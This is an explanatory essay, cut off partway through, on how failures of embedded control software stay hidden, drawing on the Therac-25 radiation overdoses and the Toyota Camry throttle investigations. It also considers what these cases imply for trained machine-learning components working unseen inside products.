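# Failures of hidden embedded control software and what they teach about unmonitored AI components

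## What embedded control software is, and four ways its failures stay hidden

Embedded control software is code that runs inside a product, reads its sensors and drives its physical parts. It sets the dose in a radiotherapy machine, moves the control surfaces of an airliner, opens circuit breakers in a power grid and meters the fuel in nearly every car. The user usually sees only a pedal, a dial or a screen. Most of the time this software works better than the cables and valves it replaced. But some of it has injured and killed people, and in several cases nobody recognised the cause for months or years. Those cases are newly relevant because manufacturers now put machine-learning models in the same hidden position.

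According to the National Research Council's *The Electronics-Intensive Automobile* (2012), embedded control software was first used in a car to control the ignition timing of the 1977 Oldsmobile Toronado. By the time of that report, a luxury car carried tens of millions of lines of code, spread across scores of small computers.

### A pedal, a computer and a throttle

In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Manufacturers began removing the cable in the late 1990s. The pedal now sends an electrical signal to a control unit, a small computer with a fixed job, and the control unit opens the throttle. Toyota's Camry is a well-documented example. Engineers examined its throttle for NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011).

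The Camry's accelerator pedal has two sensors, devices that turn a physical quantity into an electrical signal. Each produces a voltage that rises as the pedal is pressed. The second voltage starts 0.8 volts above the first, so the control unit can compare the two and detect a faulty sensor. The software uses these signals to calculate an angle for the throttle valve, from 0 to 84 degrees, and a motor turns the valve to that angle. The motor is the actuator, the part that turns an electrical command into movement. Two more sensors measure the valve's position, and the software corrects any difference from the calculated angle. If the motor loses power, springs pull the valve to 6.5 degrees, slightly more open than at idle.

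The processor in the control unit has many other jobs, such as timing the spark and the fuel. Programmers divide the work into tasks, which are programs that take turns on the processor. In his slides *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Michael Barr, an expert witness in a lawsuit against Toyota, counted 24 tasks in one version of the engine software.

The tasks run alongside several safeguards. A watchdog timer resets the processor if the software doesn't regularly restart the timer. This catches a program that has frozen completely, but a poorly designed watchdog can miss the failure of one task if the others keep restarting the timer, so Barr argues that the check has to cover every task. A vehicle's computer also stores a diagnostic trouble code when it detects a fault, such as two pedal voltages that disagree, and a mechanic reads the code later with a plug-in tool. In the Camry, a detected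 pedal-sensor fault was also meant to light a dashboard lamp and limit the throttle to about 18 degrees, enough to drive home slowly. The designers also limited what each function could command. Only the pedal could hold the throttle fully open. Cruise control could open the throttle too, but the software capped the resulting acceleration at 0.06 g, or roughly 2 km/h per second.

All of those protections depend on software to some degree, whereas an interlock physically prevents a dangerous state whatever the software commands. In many automatic cars, for example, the lever will not leave "park" until the driver presses the brake. As more cars received this device in the 1990s, reports of vehicles surging in car parks and driveways fell substantially, according to the National Research Council's *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*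 (2012). But interlocks cost money and add parts. In *The Therac-25*, her retrospective on a radiotherapy machine whose failures she had investigated, Leveson (2017) observed that makers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons often replace interlocks with software, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### From fault to failure

Engineers usually take their terms for malfunctions from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause of a malfunction. An error is a wrong internal state, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure occurs when the error reaches the system's output and the system no longer delivers correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years until some combination of inputs activates it, and an error does no harm if the program overwrites the bad value or never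 uses it.

A bit flip, in which radiation or a hardware fault changes a single stored 0 or 1, illustrates the chain from fault to error to failure. Suppose the throttle software stores its target angle as a whole number of degrees. Twenty degrees in binary is 0010100. If the first digit flips, the number becomes 1010100, which is 84, or wide open. If a particle striking the memory caused the flip, the strike is the fault, the stored 84 is the error, and the failure occurs when the motor turns the valve.

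A single flip of this kind would probably have no effect a driver could feel. By Barr's account, the Camry software recalculated the angle every 8 milliseconds, so the next calculation would replace the wrong number with the right one. The error would persist only if the task that recalculates the angle had stopped. Some memory hardware also repairs any single flipped bit automatically, and software can keep a second, inverted copy of an important number and compare the two before using it.

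The chain also continues from one component to the next, because a failed component's bad output becomes a fault in the component that receives it. A driver sees only the last failure in the chain.

Many faults are hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues call these faults elusive, and they judged that most of the design faults left in large, complex software are of this kind. A typical example is a race condition, where the result depends on the order or timing in which tasks run. A car with this fault may fail once and never again, even when driven the same way on the same road, so a mechanic's test drive that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the software is sound.

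### Four ways a failure stays hidden

A silent failure gives no alarm and leaves no record pointing to its cause. (Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for a system that stops producing any output.) Four conditions keep failures hidden, and a single case may involve several.

The operator may get no sign that the software has acted or failed. NASA's team found complaints from drivers whose cars had seemed to speed up unprompted on hills. The drivers did not realize that cruise control was working normally, holding the set speed while the traffic around them slowed. A failure triggers an alarm only if a designer thought to check for that particular deviation. NASA described a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that could in theory imitate a genuine press of the pedal without setting off any of the checks, though it found no evidence that this had happened on the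 road. Even a detected fault may produce an unclear warning. A brake fault in the Camry lit its own red lamp, while a throttle fault lit the general check-engine lamp, which can also mean a loose fuel cap. Leveson argues that medical device manufacturers similarly count on operators to catch errors but give them no means of seeing any.

A software failure may also leave no trace. An inspector can still find a frayed cable or a broken spring after the event, but a wrong number in memory disappears when the driver switches off the engine, and the car then starts normally. In 2011 NASA found no method, on the vehicle or in the workshop, for capturing what the throttle software had been doing before an event. Trouble codes helped only partly, because the US government had required them for emission control and did not require them to cover safety-critical failures. The lack of a trace is ambiguous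 evidence because, as the National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012) pointed out, a driver who presses the wrong pedal may leave no physical trace either. US investigators who found nothing wrong with a car usually concluded that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The Council thought this conclusion sound when the driver also reported a sudden, unexplained loss of braking, since nobody had found a way for the throttle electronics to disable the brakes. It added that investigators should still ask whether something in the car had prompted the mistake.

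Reports of the same failure may also never be brought together. NASA estimated that drivers in the United States reported unintended acceleration, meaning any acceleration they had not purposely caused, about once per 100,000 vehicles a year. At that rate, a dealer who looks after 2,000 cars would see one case in fifty years and have no reason to suspect a pattern. A hospital with one machine has the same problem. Someone has to collect the reports centrally, but voluntary reporting is uneven, and NASA warned that such databases can help identify symptoms but may not yield reliable rates or trends. Collecting more data does not automatically solve this, because, as Leveson notes, airlines collect so much that dangerous trends can go unnoticed until after a serious event.

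Finally, outsiders can seldom inspect the code. It belongs to the manufacturer, and the product contains only the compiled version, which is very hard to read. Barr saw Toyota's source code because of litigation, in a secure room and under confidentiality agreements. Sometimes the company that sells the product cannot read all of the code either. A Toyota engineer testified that the company did not receive the source code for a second chip, made by a supplier, that monitored the main processor. Even with access, inspection can be laborious. The Camry's engine software ran to more than 280,000 lines, and because Toyota used its own coding standard, NASA's team had to build special inspection tools and check parts of the code by hand.

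### When the hidden component is a trained model

An embedded AI component is a trained machine-learning model that works inside a larger product and that people don't use directly. In many new cars, a perception model takes frames from a camera behind the windscreen and returns a list of objects with their positions, which an ordinary control program uses to steer or brake. In some ultrasound machines, a model traces the outline of the heart's main pumping chamber, and the machine uses the outline to calculate the percentage of the chamber's blood that leaves at each beat. The driver sees the car brake and the cardiologist sees the percentage, but neither sees the model working.

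All four of the conditions above can apply to such a component. It also differs from written code in ways that make some of them worse, and the first difference is where its behaviour comes from. A programmer who writes throttle software writes the rule that links pedal to valve. The Camry's software "learned" the pedal's resting position by continually updating its value, but this only tuned one number in a rule that a person had written. A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, is a long series of multiplications and additions that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers collect images labelled with the right answers and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs match those answers as closely as possible, without anyone writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

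The code that runs a neural network can be short and correct while the network regularly misses people in wheelchairs, perhaps because few of its training images showed any. Outsiders lack access to ordinary embedded code, but even a reviewer with full access to the network would find only sound code and a very large table of numbers, the network's weights. The developers can add wheelchair images and retrain the network, but they then have to retest everything else, because the new weights may change its answers to images it previously handled correctly.

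Leveson holds that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, which the code implemented correctly. So looking for a faulty line of code was often the wrong approach even with conventional software. But a reviewer can find and dispute a written requirement. In a trained model, the choice of training examples replaces much of the written requirements, and a gap in a collection of a million images is much harder to notice than a gap in a document.

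A model's mistakes also look like its normal output. The Camry's checks worked because a broken sensor tends to give a voltage that a healthy one would not. If the ultrasound model traces the chamber badly, the machine may show 55 percent for a heart that pumps 35 percent. Both are ordinary readings, so a range check would pass either. The perception model should return an empty list of pedestrians on most frames, so an empty list that misses someone looks normal too. Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, which helps, but a network can give a wrong answer a high score, particularly for things unlike those in its training images.

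Duplication protects the pedal signal well but does little here. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies guard against hardware faults because hardware tends to fail independently, whereas guarding against a repeatable design fault takes a second version with a different design. Two copies of the same network make the same mistake when given the same frame, and even different networks may often do so if they were trained on similar images.

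The last difference is that a model's performance can change while the model stays the same. The model may meet an input unlike its training data, such as a road sign from another country, which developers call an out-of-distribution input. Inputs or conditions may also change gradually and reduce accuracy, which developers call drift. A hospital that buys a new ultrasound probe or begins to treat older patients may get worse readings from unchanged software. Conventional code depends on its surroundings too. The Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine in Leveson's study, reused code whose flaws had been harmless in an earlier machine because that machine's hardware blocked the dangerous states. Engineers can in principle list the conditions that written code assumes, but nobody has a complete list for a trained model. The usual way to find out whether a model still works is to repeatedly compare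 its answers with the correct ones where it is used.

Evidence about hidden failures comes from accident investigations; code reviews; fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault to see whether the safeguards react; complaints, injury reports and recalls; recorders in aircraft, cars and power stations; measurements by outsiders in ordinary use; experiments with monitoring devices; and surveys of the organisations that should be watching for failures. These sources have exposed some failures and missed others, and each overcomes only some of the four obstacles. For example, a code review can find a fault that left no trace, but only if someone has already connected enough reports to request the review.

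## Accident investigation: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three of them died from the effects. Four hospitals had each seen a patient with unexplained burns before a hospital physicist found a cause, helped by an operator who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed.

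No authority ever officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson noted in *Medical Devices*, a later chapter on the case. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), reconstructs the events from court depositions, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

### Two kinds of beam, one turntable

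Medical accelerators speed up electrons and aim them at a tumour. Electrons reach only fairly shallow tissue, so for deeper tumours the machine first fires them into a target, where they produce X-rays. The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays, which saved hospitals from buying two machines.

In X-ray mode, the machine needs about 100 times the electron current it uses in electron mode, because a cone-shaped filter called a flattener absorbs most of the X-rays as it evens out the beam. In electron mode, magnets sweep the narrow, low-current beam across the treatment area to spread it to a safe intensity.

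The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable that rotated the right parts into the beam. One position held the X-ray target and flattener, and another held the scanning magnets. Both also had an ion chamber, which measures the dose. A third position, called "field light", held only a mirror and a lamp to show the operator where the beam would fall on the patient. It had no detector because nobody expected a beam there. If the machine produced the beam current used for X-rays while the turntable was in either of the other two positions instead of the X-ray position, a raw and highly concentrated beam would reach the patient.

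Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25. AECL and a French firm, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding a computer to older accelerators that could run without one, and they kept the hardware safety devices. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The computer moved the turntable and also checked its position by reading three small switches.

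One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. Its tasks passed information to one another through shared variables, numbers in memory that any of them could read or change. Nothing prevented one task from changing a variable after a second task had checked it but before the second task had acted on the result.

AECL began selling the computerized version in late 1982 and installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

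### Six accidents, mostly handled one at a time

The table, based on Leveson and Turner, shows what each party knew or believed at the time. Doses are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A single treatment is typically about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body would kill about half of the people who received it.

| Date and place | Patient and estimated dose | Hospital | AECL | Regulators |
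|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 rads; lost a breast and the use of an arm | Saw a radiation burn but could not explain it; its physicist asked AECL whether the beam could come on without scanning | Replied that this was impossible; learned of the patient's lawsuit in November 1985, or in March 1986 by its own account | The FDA apparently heard nothing until after the Tyler accidents |
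| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads; died of her cancer in November | Suspected an overdose within days and stopped using the machine | Blamed a turntable switch, though it could not reproduce the failure; modified the machines in September | US and Canadian agencies knew; Canada asked in November for further changes |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Dose unknown; skin ulcer and lasting pain, later relieved by surgery | Wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986, then settled on "cause unknown" | Replied on 24 February that the machine could not have done it | No known report at the time |
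| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads; died five months later | Suspected an electric shock; returned the machine to use on 7 April | Could not reproduce the error; said that an overdose was impossible | The Texas health department alerted the FDA, on an unclear date |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 rads; died three weeks later | Withdrew the machine at once and reproduced the fault | Reproduced the fault with the hospital's help; reported to the FDA on 15 April | The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May |
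| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads; died in April | Matched the burn to the wrong turntable position | Found a different software fault after about a week; warned users on 26 January | US and Canadian agencies had routine treatment stopped in February |

Within weeks of the first accident, Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, came close to identifying the cause. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without scanning, which is more or less what had hit his patient. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not, and nobody investigated further. At first the patient's oncologist attributed the reddening to her disease or to a normal reaction, and Still's colleagues kept sending her for more treatment on the same machine. The head of radiation oncology later explained that they had never seen an overdose of that size.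 About two weeks after the accident, Still noticed a matching red patch on her back, as if a burn had passed through her body.

### The fault behind the Tyler deaths

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler prepared a man for 180 rads of electrons on his upper back. She was experienced and typed fast. She entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "beam ready" and she switched on the beam.

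The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and classed the event as a "pause", meaning a minor problem. A sheet on the side of the machine explained the number only as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered, but the operator had requested 202. She concluded that the patient had received almost nothing and pressed "P" to proceed, as operators routinely did.

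The patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up from the treatment table to find help when the second beam hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across.

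The display read low because the intense beam saturated the ion chambers, which stopped responding to further radiation. The computer therefore registered an underdose, and the worst overdoses looked the same on the screen as routine faults.

AECL sent engineers, who ran tests for a day but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later, the same operator treated a man for skin cancer on his face. She again changed "x" to "e", and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The intercom now worked, and she heard him moaning.

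This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, withdrew the machine immediately and began testing it with the operator, who remembered what she had done. After much effort they got the message to appear, and found that it did so only when they edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. His first measurement gave 804 rads, but he realised that his own ion chamber had saturated, and after adjusting his equipment he put the dose above 4,000. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error, Hager explained that the operator had to edit very fast. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

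Leveson and Turner give AECL's explanation of the fault, somewhat clarified, and warn that it leaves some questions open. In simplified form, the sequence ran as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" and went on to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte shared variable and set a flag to mark data entry as complete.
2. A data-entry routine read one byte of the variable, looked up the matching settings for an X-ray beam and loaded them. It then started setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about 8 seconds.
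3. Within those 8 seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The keyboard task stored the new mode, and the screen displayed it.
4. Another task read the other byte of the variable and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine missed the change. It did look for edits while it set the magnets, but only until the delay for the first magnet had ended, because a programming mistake cleared the flag that told it to keep looking. When all the magnets were ready, it found data entry marked as complete and went on to the next phase.

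The machine now had X-ray settings and a turntable positioned for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two. This is a race condition, because a slower operator, or one who spotted the slip earlier, would have given a correct treatment. The dependence on timing also explains why the machine had treated more than 500 patients at Tyler over two years without a serious accident, and why the danger grew as the staff became more practised.

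A second weakness was that the "complete" flag stayed set once the cursor had reached the command line, even if the cursor later moved away. AECL corrected both weaknesses. Until the new software was ready, it wrote to customers telling them to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter neither described the defect nor mentioned the hazard, and made AECL send another.

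### The same bug in the Therac-20

Users of the Therac-20 heard informally about the Tyler accidents and began to wonder about their own machines. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, tried the Tyler editing sequence on his Therac-20, and at first nothing happened. But he had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem vanished for months. Students make unusual mistakes and correct them in unusual ways, so Borger experimented with different edits. After two months he had linked certain editing sequences to the blown fuses and traced them to the bug that had killed the patients in Tyler.

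The Therac-20 had the same bug, but there it was only a nuisance, because independent circuits kept the beam off when the scanning was wrong, whatever the software commanded. Few accident investigations can compare two machines that share a bug and differ in the relevant protection. This comparison is the best evidence in the Therac-25 case for hardware interlocks that do not depend on the computer. Engineers put independent monitors beside neural networks for the same reason.

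The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired its Therac-20. Each blown fuse was a near miss, but nobody had followed them up. The interlock protected patients so well that it removed the reason to look for the bug, which then passed into the Therac-25, a machine without the interlock. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until Borger's discovery. Repeated interlock trips are evidence of a fault, but someone has to investigate them to find it.

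### A counter that returned to zero

AECL spent the rest of 1986 drafting and revising a corrective plan while the FDA asked for a proper test plan and a fuller description of the software. Hospitals kept treating patients on machines with the cursor-up key disabled. The improvements had not reached Yakima by 17 January 1987, when a patient there was due to receive 86 rads, including 7 from two brief exposures to check his position on film.

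After the film exposures, the operator rotated the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have rotated it back to the X-ray position. The console displayed "beam ready" and he switched on the beam. The machine displayed no dose and paused after five or six seconds, so he pressed "P". It paused again, and the patient reported a burning feeling in his chest. The console showed only the 7 rads from the films. Over the next few days, stripes appeared in the patient's burn that matched the slots in a tray between him and the machine. Another patient at the same hospital had developed stripes a year earlier, and the staff had filed that case under "cause unknown".

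AECL tested the machine and found nothing wrong with it. The hospital's physicist exposed film under the beam with the turntable in the field-light position, and the image seemed to match the film the operator had left under the patient. This was fairly firm evidence that the turntable had been in that position during the treatment. After a week of hardware checks, AECL turned to the software to find out how the beam could have come on with the turntable there.

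The cause was a one-byte variable, which can hold no number above 255. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, a routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to this variable on every pass. A nonzero value meant that the turntable might be in the wrong place, so another task checked the turntable's position unless the variable was zero. On every 256th pass, the variable overflowed from 255 to zero. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the software skipped the check and turned on the full 25-million-volt beam with neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place.

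Leveson and Turner class this as another type of race condition. A course handout from NYU (2013) argues instead that concurrency was never the real problem, because the same failure occurs when the two tasks are condensed into a single loop. This argument is persuasive. The mistake was using a counter where the program needed a yes-or-no value, and AECL fixed it by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number on each pass. The operator's timing still mattered, which is why the fault was so rare and why the investigators could not reproduce the accident.

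In February 1987, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The advice stood until August. One FDA director wrote in an internal memorandum that AECL's "simple software fix" might well work, but that, given past history, he was not convinced there were no other dangerous faults. He already knew of two more. Pressing the wrong key while editing could start the beam, and the software could replace a very low prescribed dose with a different value without alerting the operator.

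### Why it took so long

Hager made his discovery ten months after the first accident, and the counter fault was found nineteen months after that accident. The code's obscurity explains only part of the delay, because nobody was examining the code for most of that time.

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree. This method starts from a hazard, such as a beam of the wrong energy, and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it, giving each a probability. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode", which is close to what happened at Tyler, 4 × 10⁻⁹. It justified neither number in its report. It also stated that testing had reduced programming errors and that the analysis left out any that remained, although these were the most likely cause of both events. The figures therefore apparently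 covered only hardware faults and stray radiation inside the computer.

When AECL later included software, it gave every kind of software failure the same rate. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning a single failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car.

AECL produced another misleading number after the Hamilton accident. It suspected that one of the switches that reported the turntable's position had failed briefly. It admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure, since it had never managed to reproduce the failure, but it redesigned the switch logic so that the machine could tolerate one bad switch. It then told hospitals that the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner suspect that the figure came from the chance that a switch would fail, about 1 in 100,000. But the switch was probably not at fault. The hospital physicist at Yakima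 later gave AECL's claim as a reason why the staff had not believed that their first burned patient could have received an overdose. They considered a reaction to chemotherapy, and when they learned that the patient slept on a heating pad, they X-rayed the pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes on her hip.

Operators had learned to ignore the machine's alarms. One therapist reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions, which staff took for underdoses. Messages often gave only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64 that the operator's manual did not explain. Operators could clear a pause by pressing "P", up to five times before the machine required a full reset. The operator in one of the overdose cases testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was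 virtually impossible because the machine had "so many safety mechanisms". At Hamilton, the operator pressed "P" repeatedly while the display reported "no dose", which was reasonable given the information available, since hundreds of earlier alarms had been harmless.

Canada's radiation protection authority saw this problem before the Tyler accidents. In November 1985, it asked AECL to make any dose-rate malfunction end the treatment, so that the operator could not proceed. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had also recommended an independent sensor on the turntable, and the Canadian authority and the clinic's lawyer asked for one. AECL did not install it until after the second Yakima accident.

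Hospitals might have overcome these problems if they had known about one another's accidents. When Yakima wrote to AECL in January 1986, the company already knew of the Hamilton patient, but it replied that there had apparently been no similar damage to other patients. Hager says that AECL staff told him the same thing at Tyler in March. The warning sent to users after the Hamilton accident asked them to check the turntable by eye but did not mention that anyone had been hurt. US rules required manufacturers to report serious injuries but did not require hospitals to do so until 1990. Users learned about the accidents mostly from one another, and in 1986 they formed a group that met with AECL and the regulators. A Canadian official said the group's March 1987 meeting settled in one day what the machine needed.

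### What the investigation proved, and what it could not

The evidence for the Tyler fault is about as strong as such evidence gets, because two teams reproduced the overdose on demand, the error message matched, and the operator's account of her typing fitted the fault. For the 1987 accident at Yakima, the film shows where the turntable was, but the explanation of how it got there rests on reading the code.

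The accidents at Marietta and Hamilton and the first one at Yakima remain unexplained. An FDA official thought that the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident, and the similar injuries make that plausible. But the Therac-25 kept no record of its internal state, and without one a brief hardware failure can look the same as a software error. At Marietta the staff had switched off the printout of treatment settings. When users later asked for a printed log to help diagnose faults, AECL said that the computer lacked the memory for one. The doses are also uncertain, because the beam ran for about 0.3 seconds before the machine cut it off, and the number of pulses in that time varied greatly between machines.

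Leveson and Turner could also learn only so much about how the software came to be so fragile. They had no access to AECL's internal procedures, the programmer left the company in 1986, and the lawyers in one lawsuit could not find out anything about his training. The known history includes only harm that someone noticed. Users reported other problems that had caused underdoses of 10 to 30 percent in both modes. Because underdoses do not burn patients, no accident investigation would have uncovered them.

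Leveson and Turner concluded more broadly that finding and fixing individual bugs is the wrong way to make a machine safe, because "there will always be another bug". The accidents support this. AECL had fixed the switch at Hamilton and was fixing the editing fault from Tyler when a different fault killed a patient at Yakima. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented that death if installed in time. They included a new circuit to shut off the beam after a single abnormally strong pulse, whatever the software was doing. If the manager was right, a general safeguard would have stopped an overdose from a fault nobody had yet found.

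The final plan, approved in 1987, added that circuit along with an independent turntable sensor, hardware interlocks and clear error messages. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no dangerous paths in the routines for scanning and energy selection but could not vouch for them because they were so complex, so AECL decided to fit interlocks there as well. Edward Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that his agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the added features would prevent catastrophic results. He thought testing was unlikely ever to find all the errors that depend on an operator acting at a precise moment, since these machines had run for thousands of hours without trouble. Leveson writes in her later chapter that the software was highly reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed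 anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

In 2017, Leveson found that radiation overdoses of this type were still happening, in some cases because operators could not see or respond to an error message, and that investigators had then blamed the operators. She judged the FDA's original response impressive but its later follow-through weak. She was most critical of calculated risks. In thirty years of taking part in accident investigations or reading their reports, she had found that every software accident was preceded by a probability estimate that persuaded managers the accident could not happen. Accident files contain only the estimates that failed, however, so they cannot show how often such estimates are right. As an alternative, she pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and bars predicted probabilities. The Navy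 lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. The Navy also did other things differently, so this record does not show how much the rule contributed.

People close to the case still disagree about which weaknesses mattered most. Leveson and Turner called the user interface "really a side issue". In *Therac-25 Accidents* (*IEEE Computer*, 2024), a medical physicist gave it more weight, attributing the deaths of two patients to software bugs, a poor interface, an obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting that something was badly wrong. A full shutdown would have spared the first Tyler patient his second exposure, but it would not have helped the second patient, who died after a single exposure.

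## Code review and fault injection: the Toyota throttle software

The Therac-25 investigators worked back from an overdose to the code, but the experts on Toyota had to begin with the code because nobody could make a car repeat the runaway acceleration that drivers described. Two teams read the software that controlled the Camry's throttle. NASA's engineers, working for the US government, found no defect that would open the throttle by itself. Engineers working for people suing Toyota found several weaknesses that they thought could do so, and in 2013 a jury agreed with them.

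### The recalls, a crash and a verdict

Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle in the 2002 model year. When drivers complained of cars speeding up on their own, the company offered mechanical explanations, admitting that loose floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and that some pedals had become sticky (Michigan Public, 2011). It recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States, according to Circuits Assembly's *Toyota Under Fire*, a review of a book about the crisis. Plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits blamed the electronics instead.

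One of them arose from a crash in Oklahoma in September 2007. Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry with a friend, Barbara Schwarz. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, gives the plaintiffs' account. The foot brake did not stop the car, so Bookout applied the parking brake, which left a 150-foot skid mark from the right rear tyre and a 25-foot mark from the left. The Camry ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Schwarz died of her injuries, and Bookout took five months to recover. At the trial the two sides disputed whether Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

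The case reached a jury in October 2013. According to Yoshida's *Toyota Case* (2013), it was the first in which jurors heard extensive testimony from embedded-software experts. The jury awarded $3 million, found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", and was about to consider punitive damages when the company settled. Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' main software expert, wrote that month in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that about 500 injury cases were still pending.

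In the same month, another jury cleared Toyota of liability for a woman's death in a 2006 Camry, as Cars.com reported in *Jury Finds Toyota Not Liable in Camry Driver's Death* (2013). Her family's lawyer had argued that Toyota should have fitted a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver presses the brake.

### NASA's search

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) brought in NASA in the spring of 2010, and NASA's engineers finished their report the following January. They had access to Toyota's designers, drawings and source code, and to six cars whose owners had complained of unintended acceleration. They assumed the electronics had a flaw and looked for where it could be.

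The engineers used automated checkers to scan the code for suspicious constructions. They also used SPIN, a program that searches a simplified model of the software for logic errors. They rebuilt the throttle functions as mathematical models and compared these with a test bench made of a real pedal, control unit and throttle. They deliberately shorted and disconnected circuits, and exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels that certification requires. The interference slowed or stalled some engines but never made a car accelerate.

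The typical complaint described a sudden, large throttle opening that lasted seconds or minutes, left no trouble code and never happened again. NASA could think of two electronic failures that fitted this description.

One possibility was a pair of faults in the pedal sensors. The control unit compares the two pedal voltages, so a failure can escape detection only if it shifts both together, as a foot would. That takes two stray electrical connections, each with a resistance in a narrow range, in the right places and at the right times. NASA found one of these connections in a pedal from a vehicle named in a complaint. A tin whisker, a thin conducting crystal that sometimes grows out of tin plating, had joined the two sensor outputs. A second whisker of similar length had grown near another terminal without touching it, and pedals that had not failed contained whiskers in similar places.

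NASA recreated the first connection in a 2005 Camry, and the car's response depended on when the connection formed:

- If it formed during a drive, the car stored a trouble code, lit the warning lamp and limited the throttle.
- After the driver switched the car off and on again, the lamp stayed lit, but the limit worked only when the driver pressed the pedal quickly. With a slow press, the car responded jerkily and could reach full throttle, and pressing the brake did not close it.
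- If the connection formed while the car was parked, and the driver started it with the pedal partly pressed, the car stored no code at all.

Releasing the pedal closed the throttle every time, so this fault alone did not reproduce the runaway that drivers had described. But a car with this fault had lost part of its protection against a second one.

NASA doubted that the second fault was happening on the road. Most cars with the first fault should have stored a code, and warranty records showed no excess of pedal codes to match the complaints. Electrical measurements on the six cars showed no sign of the necessary connections, and NHTSA found no proof of a second fault in 188 data sets from other vehicles that were the subject of complaints.

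The other possible cause was a malfunction in the main processor. It would have to open the throttle by itself, keep the fuel and spark working so that the engine produced power, and go undetected by the second chip that monitors the main one. NASA searched the code for a path that could start such a malfunction and found none.

NASA concluded that its tests had not shown the electronics to be a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". It said that no reasonable amount of testing can prove that software this complex has no errors. Toyota reported 35 million miles of whole-system testing between 2005 and 2010, while drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused all of those events and none had gone unreported, Toyota's testing would have had only about a 1 in 40 chance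 of encountering one.

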